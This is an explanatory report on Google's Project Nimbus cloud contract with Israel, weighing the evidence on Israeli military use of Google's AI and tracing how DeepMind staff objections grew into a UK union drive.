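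Google says that Israeli ministries must comply with its terms of service and its acceptable use policy, which forbids customers from violating other people's legal rights. The finance ministry confirmed to The Intercept that Nimbus has its own amended terms, which are confidential. In a memo written a few months after the signing, Israeli officials noted with satisfaction that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms to the contract. Google's statement can be literally true if "terms of service" means the amended terms, but outsiders cannot tell from it what is forbidden.

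Some evidence supports Google's position. The New York Times reported that, during the negotiations, Israel said Google could suspend customers who violated its terms of service or acceptable use policy, which conflicts with The Wire's account. The leaked final contract is probably better evidence of what the parties signed, since the Times relied on documents that Google had prepared for its executives. Both accounts might also be true if Google has a right to suspend customers but the amended terms make that right almost impossible to use. According to The Intercept, Google's own reviewers wrote in a leaked report that they expected any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements to be resolved in Israel's favour.

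### The payment signal

Israel also worried that a foreign court might order Google or Amazon to hand over its data for a criminal investigation. American law can compel American companies to do this even when the data is stored abroad, and a court can forbid them to tell the customer. The contract reportedly uses a coded payment, called "special compensation", to get around such a gag order.

If a court ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, Google would reportedly comply, then send the signal by paying the Israeli government a sum in shekels within 24 hours. The amount would be the international dialling code of the country that received the data, followed by enough zeros to make four digits. Google would pay 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). On the same pattern, a British order would produce a payment of 4,400 shekels.

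If the gag order bars Google from even hinting at the country, Google pays 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000. Israel would then know that someone had obtained its data, but not who.

Lawyers, including several former American prosecutors, told The Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and might break the secrecy rules it was designed to avoid. Others thought it might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials had also written that their demands "might collide" with American law, according to The Wire.

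Google said it was "false" to "imply that we somehow were involved in illegal activity" and "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or elsewhere. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's finance ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless".

None of these replies denies that the clause exists. Google declined to discuss which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and neither company answered questions about whether it had ever sent such a payment. Google's own files, which The Intercept had described five months earlier, offer partial support. They show that Google had to tell Israel about foreign legal inquiries as early as possible and to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" requests for access, though The Intercept did not mention a payment code. The evidence that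 Google accepted unusual duties to protect Israel's data is therefore strong, but there is no public evidence that it has used the signal.

### What Google's reviewers warned before the deal

Google's executives knew about many of these problems before they signed the contract. In January 2021, about three months before the award, lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed its risks for them. The reviewers warned that Google's services could contribute to human rights abuses, for example by Israel in the West Bank, and that this could damage the company's reputation. The New York Times first reported the warnings in December 2024, and The Intercept published more of their contents in May 2025.

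The reviewers' most important worry was that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. Google would also have no power to restrict what kinds of information the Ministry of Defense or Shin Bet moved to the cloud. A Google employee also told The Intercept in 2022 that the company had "no technical capacity" to monitor its cloud customers. Google may therefore be unable to check whether its public assurances about Nimbus are true.

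Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to advise it on human rights, recommended that Google withhold AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, as it had done in some other countries. The consultancy also recommended that Google check how customers used the service and write its AI Principles into the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance. The New York Times reported that Google did not withhold the tools and Israel did not add the principles to the contract.

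After Google won the contract, its staff wrote a second report. They warned that Google could not answer requests from foreign law enforcement without consulting Israel, and sometimes needed Israel's approval, which could cause the company to "breach international legal orders". Google also had to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive government information they could not share with the rest of the company. The team would train and take part in joint drills with Israeli security agencies. Google's cloud business offered no other country such an arrangement at the time, according to the internal reports that The Intercept obtained.

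The reviews were predictions of what might happen, so they do not show that Israel misused Google's technology. Companies request such reviews to learn what could go wrong, and approving a deal despite the risks does not prove bad faith. The warnings could still matter in court. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer in The Hague, told The Intercept that a lawsuit might depend on whether Google "knew or should have known" that its software was contributing to atrocities. There is almost no precedent for holding a software supplier responsible in this way.

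Google has said little about the reviews. It told The New York Times that it follows a consistent process for public-sector contracts, including checks against its AI Principles. It answered detailed questions from The Intercept by repeating an old statement that it had been "very clear about the Nimbus contract" and that nothing had changed. That spring Alphabet's board advised shareholders to vote against an independent audit of how customers in conflict zones use its products, arguing that its existing oversight was enough. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, had been asking Google about the risks of Nimbus since late 2024. In April the group complained in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that Google kept promising to respond but had still not given a meaningful answer.

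## What is the evidence that the Israeli military has used Google's AI?

Internal Google documents show that Israel's Ministry of Defense was using Google's AI services during the war in Gaza and wanted more. Outsiders know much less about what the military used them for. A former Google employee alleges that a military contractor used Gemini to analyse aerial video. Google admits answering the contractor's request for help but says the account was too small to matter. No public evidence shows that Israel has used Google's AI to choose targets.

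| Claim | State of the evidence | Google technology |
|---|---|---|
| The military had access to Google's cloud and AI tools | Strong: a draft contract and internal documents | Storage and general AI tools |
| The military asked for more AI, including Gemini | Strong: internal documents | General AI tools, later DeepMind's Gemini |
| Intelligence officers used Google Photos to recognise faces in Gaza | Fairly strong: anonymous Israeli officials | A free consumer product |
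| A contractor used Gemini on drone video | Partial: a support request, with no proven link to Gaza | DeepMind's Gemini |
| The military used Google's AI to choose targets | No public evidence | None identified |

### Requests for more AI after 7 October 2023

The Intercept reported in 2024 that the Israeli military and the Ministry of Defense were Nimbus customers. The best evidence of what they wanted comes from documents described in The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel's military after Hamas attack*, published in January 2025. In the weeks after the attack, an employee in Google's cloud division escalated the ministry's requests for more access to AI. The ministry urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex, Google's AI platform, so it was presumably using Vertex already.

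The employee warned that the military would turn to Amazon if Google did not quickly give it more access. In mid-November 2023 the employee thanked a co-worker for helping with the request, which suggests that Google granted at least some of it.

In the spring and summer of 2024, Google employees asked for additional AI access for the Israeli military. In late November, an employee requested access to Gemini because the military wanted to develop its own AI assistant to process documents and audio. The Post did not report whether Google approved this request.

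The first requests are evidence about Google's general AI tools and almost certainly not about Gemini, which Google released only in December 2023. The November 2024 request matters more to DeepMind staff because it named Gemini, the model they build.

Google, Amazon and the Israeli military all declined to comment on the report. The Post acknowledged that the documents do not show how the military used the technology, which could have been used for administrative work far from the front. A senior Israeli officer had told the newspaper that the military was testing generative AI from several companies. One use was to scan audio, video and text for an audit of the military's operations before the Hamas attack. An assistant for documents and audio would suit both that audit and an intelligence unit processing thousands of intercepted calls.

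Ynetnews's summary of the story claimed more than the evidence supported. It attributed a Google employee's warning about Amazon to the ministry, and said that the assistant was "presumably for operational purposes". It also described Habsora, an Israeli targeting system, as if the Google documents had revealed its use. The Post's information about Habsora came from its own earlier reporting, and the Post said it was unclear whether the system or its development had involved any commercial cloud service.

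### Israeli officials on the cloud's role in the fighting

Gaby Portnoy, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in early 2024 that "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting" thanks to the Nimbus public cloud. He said these things played a significant part in the victory but refused to elaborate. The Post took the remark from People and Computers, the Israeli media outlet that hosted the conference.

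Portnoy did not single out Google, and Amazon, which also supplies Nimbus, could have provided whatever Portnoy had in mind. The directorate is a civilian agency responsible for cyber defence, so Portnoy was not speaking as a commander who had used the service in combat. The remark is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Nimbus had nothing to do with the war. Israeli technology executives had said before the war that the project was not related to surveillance at all, according to The Media Line's *Google's Project Nimbus a 'Game-Changer' for Israel*, but Google and Amazon had not yet built the system at that point.

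In July 2024, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the military's central computing unit, told a conference called "IT for IDF" that the most important thing the cloud companies offered was advanced AI. Dembinsky said that working with them had given the military "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. The slides for the talk included Google Cloud's logo. Dembinsky was in a position to know what the military used, but the published remarks do not separate Google's contribution from those of Amazon and Microsoft.

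The talk featured in an August 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which Responsible Statecraft republished. According to earlier media reports, Israel's defence bodies would put only unclassified material on the Nimbus cloud. The investigation found that, since at least October 2023, large cloud companies had been providing storage and AI services to army units that handle classified information. Security sources said the military had bought far more from Google, Amazon and Microsoft since the war began, and that most of its purchases from Google and Amazon went through Nimbus.

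If this is right, Google's claim that Nimbus is "not directed at" classified military work looks doubtful. The claim could still be true, because a unit that handles secrets can also rent a cloud service for its unclassified work.

The investigation's most serious finding was about Amazon. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary, the Military Intelligence Directorate stored surveillance data, including billions of audio files, on Amazon's cloud and on rare occasions used the data to confirm air strikes intended to kill particular people. The military bought AI tools from Google and Microsoft, but the summary does not connect those tools to the strikes. Critics who treat Nimbus as a single system can easily attribute Amazon's part to Google.

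### Google Photos and face recognition in Gaza

In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence officers were using Google Photos, a photo storage app, to identify people in Gaza. The report, *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, described a secret programme involving Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. The programme also used software from Corsight, a private Israeli company.

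Google Photos groups pictures that seem to show the same person, so a user can label a face once and then find other pictures of that person. The military uploaded a database of people it already knew about, so it could use the same feature to look for them in new images. The programme could pick out faces from crowds and grainy drone footage, according to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point.

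The programme began as a search for Israeli hostages. After the ground offensive started, the military increasingly used it to find people with ties to Hamas or other armed groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*. Three security officials told the Times about the programme because they considered it a misuse of time and resources.

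The system wrongly identified some civilians as having ties to Hamas, and the Lieber Institute cites whistleblowers who said that such errors led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. It is unclear how many of the errors came from Google Photos and how many from Corsight's software.

Google told the Times that Photos is a free consumer product and does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs. This does not rebut the report, because the military supplied the identities itself. But it supports the conclusion in Engadget's *Israel's military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza* that Google apparently did not collaborate directly in the programme.

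This is the clearest report of Israeli intelligence officers using a Google product in Gaza, but it does not closely match the union's complaint. Anyone can use Google Photos without a government contract, so cancelling Nimbus would not stop the military from using it, and the report did not involve Gemini. Breese cites the Times report as evidence that the Ministry of Defense used the AI tools on Google Cloud to identify Palestinians, but the report was about Google Photos, and Google did not allow facial recognition in Cloud Vision.

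One officer told the Times that Unit 8200 had been ordered to create a "hit list" of Hamas members who took part in the 7 October attack. The military then brought in Corsight to build a face recognition programme. This is probably the closest the public reporting comes to linking a Google product to decisions about whom to attack, but the passage about the list concerns Corsight and does not say that a match in Google Photos led to a strike.

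### Gemini and the drone video

In August 2025 a former Google employee filed a confidential complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American agency that regulates financial markets. The former employee alleged that Google had broken its own AI Principles by helping an Israeli military contractor analyse drone video. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) made the complaint public in February 2026.

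The main evidence is a July 2024 request to Google's customer support from an Israeli military email address. The sender wanted Gemini to be more reliable at identifying objects in aerial footage, such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers, after finding a bug that sometimes made it miss them. The sender's name matched that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company. The former Google employee alleges that CloudEx works for the military. CloudEx also sponsored the conference where Dembinsky spoke.

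Google's staff made suggestions and ran some internal tests. After several messages, the CloudEx employee said the problem had resolved itself. The correspondence is evidence that somebody tried to use Gemini this way, but weak evidence that Google's help made a difference. The complaint also alleges that a Google employee copied on the first message worked on the Israeli military's cloud account.

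Google said it had answered "a general use question, as we would for any customer", and had provided no further technical help. It denied breaking its AI Principles, saying that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which made "any meaningful usage of AI impossible". CloudEx and the Israeli military did not respond to the Post.

The argument about size is weaker than it sounds. The Post noted that one of Google's video analysis services tracks objects for free for the first 1,000 minutes, then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 a month would pay for nearly 39 hours of footage, including the free allowance, though this is only a rough guide because Gemini's prices may have been different. That is very little footage for an air force that flies drones around the clock, but plenty for testing whether the model works. The spending figure also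 covers only one account, and the military may have had others.

Whether the use broke the rules would depend more on its purpose than on the amount of footage or the monthly bill. Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, still in force at the time, had no exception for small customers. Spotting an armoured vehicle from the air could help with an air strike, but it could also help an army keep track of its own vehicles. Neither Google nor the former employee has shown what the purpose was.

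The link to Gaza is the weakest part of the allegation. According to the Post, the complaint claims that the request was related to Israel's operations there but cites no specific evidence. The objects on the list also raise doubt, because Hamas fights mostly on foot and has no fleet of armoured vehicles. The footage might therefore have shown Israeli forces, an exercise or another front.

The SEC had not announced any action when the Post published its story. Anyone can file a complaint with the agency, and it does not have to investigate. If it did, it would consider only whether Google misled investors by saying one thing about its AI and doing another. Even a ruling against Google would not establish that Gemini contributed to a war crime.

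The complaint draws on internal documents but doesn't prove the connection to Gaza. The software developer who spoke to The National three months later mentioned drone footage from Gaza, but only as a possible use of the models, and cited no incident, document or date. Press coverage of the complaint may well have prompted the developer's example, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

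The same caution applies to other employees, because working at DeepMind does not give them access to Google Cloud's dealings with the Israeli military. They may be relying on the same newspapers as everyone else. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries, had been working on electricity grids. According to Breese, she tried to persuade colleagues by sending them news articles about Nimbus. Steinhorn's interviews with two employees, published on 1 December 2026, confirm that Gaza was an important reason for the union drive but contain no new evidence of what Israel did with the technology.

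### Choosing targets

Israel's military uses AI to help choose targets. The Post described Habsora as a system the military developed internally. It combines hundreds of algorithms to analyse data such as satellite images and intercepted communications, and produces coordinates of possible targets such as tunnels and rockets. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that another system, of the same name, marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants whom the military could kill, with little human oversight. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its information systems were only tools for analysts.

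In the most recent account, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI let the military find targets fast enough for a larger bombing campaign than its ordinary procedures could have supported. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, also argues that approving strikes one at a time made the whole campaign look lawful. However, no public evidence connects Habsora or Lavender, the military's AI targeting systems, to Google.

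There is more evidence about Microsoft. The Associated Press reported in early 2025 that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could cross-check with its own targeting systems. In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed selling AI services to the military, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, according to Fortune. Four months later, after the reports about intercepted phone calls, Microsoft cut off some of the military's services.

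Microsoft's first review is a good reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the lack of evidence against Google. A supplier often cannot see what a customer does with its software, and Google's customers can train their own models and run them elsewhere. Israel could have used Google's technology in targeting without the public, or even Google, finding out. That possibility is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that Israel did so.

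### Would administrative use make Google complicit?

DeepMind's leaders reportedly say the work is only administrative. The employee whose statement the CWU circulated replied that even administrative work makes the war cheaper and faster. In the version The Verge Today printed, the employee also said staff did not want their models "complicit in violations of international law".

It is hard to see how the leaders could be sure, because Google's reviewers had warned before the Nimbus deal that the company would see little of how Israel used the service. The requests the Post described could all have been for administration, but no published evidence shows that they were. The same software can also do both administrative and intelligence work; for example, a model that summarises audio for an internal audit can summarise intercepted phone calls.

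Even if the leaders are right, Google could in theory be complicit. International criminal tribunals have generally held that a person aids a crime by giving practical help that substantially affects it, knowing that the help contributes to the crime. The helper does not have to want the crime to happen. For genocide, the helper must also know that the perpetrator intends to destroy the group. The International Criminal Court has a stricter rule, under which the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The court can try only individuals, so in principle it could try Google's executives but not Google itself.

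A supplier's criminal liability can depend on what the supplier knew. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq large quantities of a chemical that Saddam Hussein's government used to make mustard gas in the 1980s. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of the government's genocidal intent.

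Software for paperwork contributes much less directly to a killing than an ingredient for poison gas does. A prosecutor would have to identify a crime, show that Google's service had a substantial effect on it, and prove what the people responsible at Google knew. The employee's argument that administrative savings free up money for fighting probably would not be enough, since it would apply to nearly everything an army buys. Knowledge may be easier to prove for sales after September 2025, when a UN commission accused Israel of genocide. But Israel denies the charge, the International Court of Justice has not ruled on it, and the requests the Post reported predate the commission's findings.

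Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Google, Twitter and Facebook for aiding the group, whose supporters used their platforms. The US Supreme Court ruled against the family in 2023, partly because the companies had treated those supporters like any other users. Google relied on much the same idea when it said it helped the CloudEx employee "as we would for any customer". This comparison fits Nimbus less well, because Google negotiated special terms with Israel and Google employees pushed the ministry's requests through the company. The case also concerned an American anti-terrorism law, so it would not decide whether Google was complicit under international law.

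### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not legally binding, but they set a higher standard for companies than criminal law does. Under the principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, and if it has done so, it should stop and help repair the harm. It should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it has not contributed to them. If it cannot influence the customer, it should consider ending the relationship.

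To hold Google responsible under the principles for harm done by the Israeli military, someone would need to show a connection between Google's product and that particular harm. The connection would be weak for a payroll program and much stronger for a tool that helped intelligence officers decide whom to arrest.

But the principles also require "due diligence", which means a company should look for harm its products might do, act on what it finds and check whether its actions worked. It should do this more thoroughly when the risk is greater. Google therefore cannot meet the standard just by pointing out that nobody has proved misuse. The EFF makes this argument too. It writes that "waiting for definitive proof is not responsible risk management" and calls such waiting "willful blindness".

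The Nimbus contract reportedly prevents Google from cutting Israel off, even if Israel breaks Google's own rules. Israeli officials wanted this protection partly because they feared that activists would sue the companies in European countries if their products were linked to human rights violations, according to Pearls and Irritations' *'No restrictions' and a secret 'wink'*. Google appears to have signed away much of the influence that the Guiding Principles expect a company to use. This would make it harder for Google to respond if its products caused harm, though it doesn't prove that they did.

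In October 2026 Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing and signing public-sector contracts, which includes complying with its acceptable use policy and its AI Principles. The Chinese news site Guancha reported the statement in *"我为自己的工作感到羞耻"* ("I feel ashamed of my work"). Google did not explain in the statement how it would detect misuse after signing a contract.

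### What Francesca Albanese said about Alphabet

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in the occupied Palestinian territories, accused Google of failing this test. Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council and do not speak for the UN as a whole. Her report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (2025), named 48 companies, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, that she said were involved in Israel's occupation and its conduct in Gaza. She presented it to the council on 3 July 2025.

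Albanese wrote that Alphabet and Amazon had given Israel "virtually government-wide access to their cloud and AI technologies", according to MV Republic. The long list of public bodies that must buy from them under Nimbus supports this. She also wrote that Microsoft and "the Project Nimbus consortium" had provided cloud and AI infrastructure when the military's own cloud overloaded in October 2023. This second claim closely resembles what the security sources told +972 and Local Call, so it may not be independent evidence. It also treats Google and Amazon as a single supplier, so it doesn't show what Google provided.

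She also claimed that Ministry of Defense spending "largely" funded Nimbus, according to Changing Times' *UN Special Rapporteur denounces Israel's 'genocide economy'*. This is partly right. Google expected the ministry to be its biggest Nimbus customer, but to provide only about 42% of its revenue from the deal. These forecasts do not cover Amazon.

Albanese argued that proper due diligence would have led Alphabet and several other technology companies to end their involvement "long ago", Computer Weekly reported. She called on companies to stop all activities that cause, contribute to or are directly linked to abuses of Palestinians. Her demand is stricter than the Guiding Principles, which usually let a company that is only linked to an abuse try to influence its customer before leaving. Her position makes more sense if Google cannot restrict what Israel does, because Google would then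 have little influence to use.

Israel's mission to the UN in Geneva called the report legally groundless and defamatory. The United States imposed sanctions on Albanese in July 2025, accusing her of waging "lawfare" against Americans and Israelis. Other UN experts condemned the sanctions as an attack on human rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly responded to a discussion of the report on an internal forum for DeepMind staff. He wrote that using the word "genocide" about Gaza was deeply offensive to many Jewish people who had suffered actual genocides, and called the UN "transparently antisemitic". His comments did not address how the Israeli military had used Google's technology.

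## How did objections to Google's work for Israel grow into a union drive?

Google staff had been protesting against the company's work for Israel for more than three years when the DeepMind union drive became public in April 2025. Their letters had not persuaded Google to give up any of that work. Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance seems to have pushed DeepMind staff towards a union, because they had relied on that pledge in their earlier appeals to management. Organisers gave Israel as one of their two main reasons, but the unions they turned to had built up their presence at Google over layoffs and pay.

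### The promise DeepMind obtained in 2014

TIME reported in August 2024 that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's leaders obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. TIME did not quote the promise and neither side has published it, so it is unclear whether it was a binding condition of the sale, or whether it covered Google's customers as well as Google itself. The second question hardly mattered in 2014, when DeepMind was a small research company with almost nothing to sell to an army, but it matters a great deal now that Google Cloud sells DeepMind's models.

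DeepMind's leaders hoped an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the technology, but the board met only once. Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles, which applied to the whole company and were weaker than the 2014 promise. They ruled out weapons but not military customers. They also let Google build technology that might do harm if the company concluded "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks".

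For years DeepMind worked fairly independently of Google's headquarters in California. Its leaders tried to secure more autonomy in 2021 and failed, and its 2023 merger with Google Brain tied it more closely to the rest of the company. In April 2024 a DeepMind employee told TIME that colleagues might have been unhappy about defence contracts in the past, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

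The AI Principles came out of a staff protest. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone footage programme. Google did not renew the contract and wrote the principles in response to the outcry, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the American privacy group EPIC. Staff who later objected to Nimbus therefore had some reason to think a letter could work. But Google could leave Maven by letting the contract run out, whereas Israel had written the Nimbus contract to make leaving difficult.

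### The 2021 letter and No Tech for Apartheid

In October 2021, six months after Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract, more than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers signed a letter calling on both companies to pull out of it and cut their ties with the Israeli military. They wrote that the technology "allows for further surveillance of and unlawful data collection on Palestinians" and helps Israel expand its settlements, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. Their claims were mostly predictions, since Google had not yet opened its Israeli data centres.

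The signatories withheld their names "because we fear retaliation", so outsiders could not check who had signed. The 90 at Google were fewer than one in a thousand of its employees at the time, though fear may have kept others from signing. Both companies kept the contract.

The letter grew into a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid, which Google and Amazon workers ran with two American activist groups, MPower Change and Jewish Voice for Peace. The name refers to the accusation that Israel practises apartheid against Palestinians, which Israel rejects. In September 2022, Google workers and Palestinian rights activists again called on Google to leave Nimbus.

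By then Ariel Koren, one of the best-known opponents of the contract, had resigned. Koren, a marketing manager who had helped lead the push against Nimbus in 2021, said that Google had retaliated against her. Google denied it, and the American labour regulator dismissed the case (Botros, 2022, *Google worker who opposed contract with Israel quits*).

No Tech for Apartheid wanted Google to abandon the whole contract, including services for civilian ministries. It was mainly an American campaign about Google's cloud business, in which DeepMind had no special role. In April 2024 it organised sit-ins at Google offices, and Google dismissed dozens of employees. A month later, DeepMind staff made their own, much more conciliatory appeal.

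### The DeepMind letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter dated 16 May 2024. They made up about 5% of the laboratory's staff in all countries, according to TIME, which obtained a copy. They asked DeepMind's leaders to do the following:

- investigate allegations that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud;
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology;
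- set up a body to keep military customers from using the technology in future.

The signatories did not name Israel and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". But they linked to TIME's April story about Google's contract with the Israeli Ministry of Defense, and to reports alleging that Israel used AI for mass surveillance and to choose bombing targets in Gaza. They also linked to a report that Israeli arms makers had to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. Concern about Israel clearly prompted the letter, though its demands applied to every army. Leaving Israel out may have made the letter easier to sign for colleagues who disagreed about the war.

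The signatories treated DeepMind's managers as likely allies, writing that they believed the leadership "shares our concerns". They argued that military work broke Google's own AI Principles. To prove this, they would have needed evidence of a forbidden use, such as weapons, which is presumably why they first asked for an investigation.

Google replied publicly with its usual statement that Nimbus was "not directed at" sensitive military work. The signatories had already objected in their letter that this statement did not deny that Google's technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance. One of them told TIME the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

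Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered staff at a town hall in June. She told them that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its cloud customers. She also said she was proud of Google's record on responsible AI, which was why she had joined and stayed.

The complaint was about how customers used general-purpose technology, whereas Ibrahim's assurance covered only DeepMind's own applications. The terms of service she cited applied to customers, but Google had limited means of checking whether they complied.

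By August Google had met none of the three demands, according to four people who spoke to TIME. "We have received no meaningful response from leadership," one of them said. Two years later, in 2026, the unions demanded an independent ethics body, which closely resembles the new governance body requested in this letter.

### Google changes its AI Principles

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the section of its AI Principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue". It had ruled out technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", including weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). It had also ruled out technologies that gather or use information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025).

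Google replaced it with a section on "responsible development and deployment". In that section, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The old principles had already ruled out technologies "whose purpose contravenes" the same principles of international law and human rights. Google turned a ban on certain products into a description of how it would handle all its products. An employee who learned that Google was building a weapon could previously say that it had promised not to, but the new wording allows Google to build one if it considers its oversight appropriate.

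Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the new approach in a blog post. They wrote that AI "has evolved rapidly" since 2018 (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*) and described a "global competition" for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape (Fortune, 2025). They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments that share values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights should work together.

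This is a serious argument for working with democratic governments on defence, because if companies with ethical objections refuse, those governments may have worse technology than their rivals or buy it from less careful suppliers. But it gives little reason to drop a ban on surveillance that violates international norms, since a democracy that respects human rights should not need such surveillance. It also does little to address the objections to Nimbus. Staff were worried about what the Israeli military was doing in Gaza, and that concern remains even though Israel is a democracy.

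When the news agency AFP asked Google about the change, a spokesperson referred it to a post on the principles that did not mention the promises Google had removed, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. That timing does not show that the new administration influenced the decision.

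The change had no direct effect on Nimbus, but it probably affected DeepMind staff more. The signatories of the 2024 letter had asked managers to uphold a published rule, which Google had now dropped. They had also believed that DeepMind's leaders supported them, but Hassabis, who had run the laboratory when it obtained the 2014 promise, was now publicly defending the new policy.

### The petition to restore the pledge

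According to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, several hundred employees signed a petition asking Google to reverse the decision. Foxglove is a British campaign group supporting a former DeepMind engineer who helped organise the petition. If Foxglove's figure is right, more people signed the petition than the 2024 letter. This does not necessarily mean that opposition to the work for Israel had grown, because the petition was about weapons and surveillance for any customer.

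Google did not restore the pledge. The engineer says that, after the petition and other internal protests, human resources staff discouraged any communication that criticised the new principles or linked Google to the war in Gaza. The engineer kept distributing flyers and posters, was dismissed later in 2025, and has taken Google to an employment tribunal. A DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the account "does not accurately reflect the facts", and that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with company policies.

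Neither Foxglove nor Computer Weekly gives the date of the petition. Staff may have been collecting signatures while colleagues were joining a union, so the move from petitions to organising was probably less orderly than it seems.

### The April 2025 report of a union drive

On 26 April 2025, less than three months after the change to the principles, the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London had sought to join the CWU in the previous weeks. The figure came from three people briefed on the move. Google, DeepMind and the CWU did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025).

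The people involved told the Financial Times that the union drive arose mainly from growing discontent after Google dropped its pledge and disquiet over media reports that Google was selling cloud services and AI to the Israeli Ministry of Defense. An engineer said that staff were worried about the use of their work in Gaza. According to The Decoder's summary, five employees had already resigned over these concerns, and the previous May's letter to management had not resolved them. The CWU described the staff's main concerns as ethical, not financial.

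Three other outlets relied on the Financial Times's reporting and differed mostly in how much they emphasised Israel. Reuters put the challenge to sales with Israeli links in its first sentence. The Jewish Chronicle's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* (2025) went further. Tech Monitor wrote that organisers were presenting the campaign as one about transparency, workplace rights and ethical oversight. These reports support the conclusion that Israel was a major cause of the drive, but not that all 300 people wanted to join because of it.

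It is unclear from the reports how many of the 300 became members. If all of them did, the CWU would have had close to 30% of the roughly 1,000 staff that the unions asked to represent a year later, a strong start in an industry where few people belong to unions.

### The wider Google campaign and the 2025 arbitration case

The CWU already had experience at Google when DeepMind staff approached it. Interest in unions had grown across the company's British offices after the mass layoffs of early 2023, which CWU's *Google Workers* calls "callous and un-Googley". Activists delivered letters of concern signed by hundreds of colleagues. By the union's own account, these activists made sure that Google met the legal minimum standards for redundancies, a kind of practical result that the letters about Israel had not achieved.

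The two unions launched their joint campaign for recognition at Google UK in August 2024, the month TIME published the DeepMind letter. Unite did not mention Israel in its announcement. Its guide for staff included the question of whether recognition for "just pay, hours & holidays" would be too limiting, so organisers evidently expected that doubt well before the DeepMind request.

On 21 November 2025 the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) listed a case between Unite, the CWU and Google UK Limited. Although this was seven months after the Financial Times story, the case more likely came out of the wider campaign than the DeepMind drive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the unions had been collecting signatures for the CAC from anyone Google employed in the UK, and they made a separate application for DeepMind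 staff on 12 November 2026.

As of April 2026, the committee's listing did not show which group of staff the case covered or give an outcome. The application had not led to recognition by May 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee had rejected it, the unions had withdrawn it, or it was still open.

The rules at the time made it difficult to organise a large group. A union had to show that a majority of the proposed group was likely to favour recognition, so the two unions needed a petition. To represent all of Google's British workforce of about 7,000, they would have needed evidence of support from more than 3,500 people.

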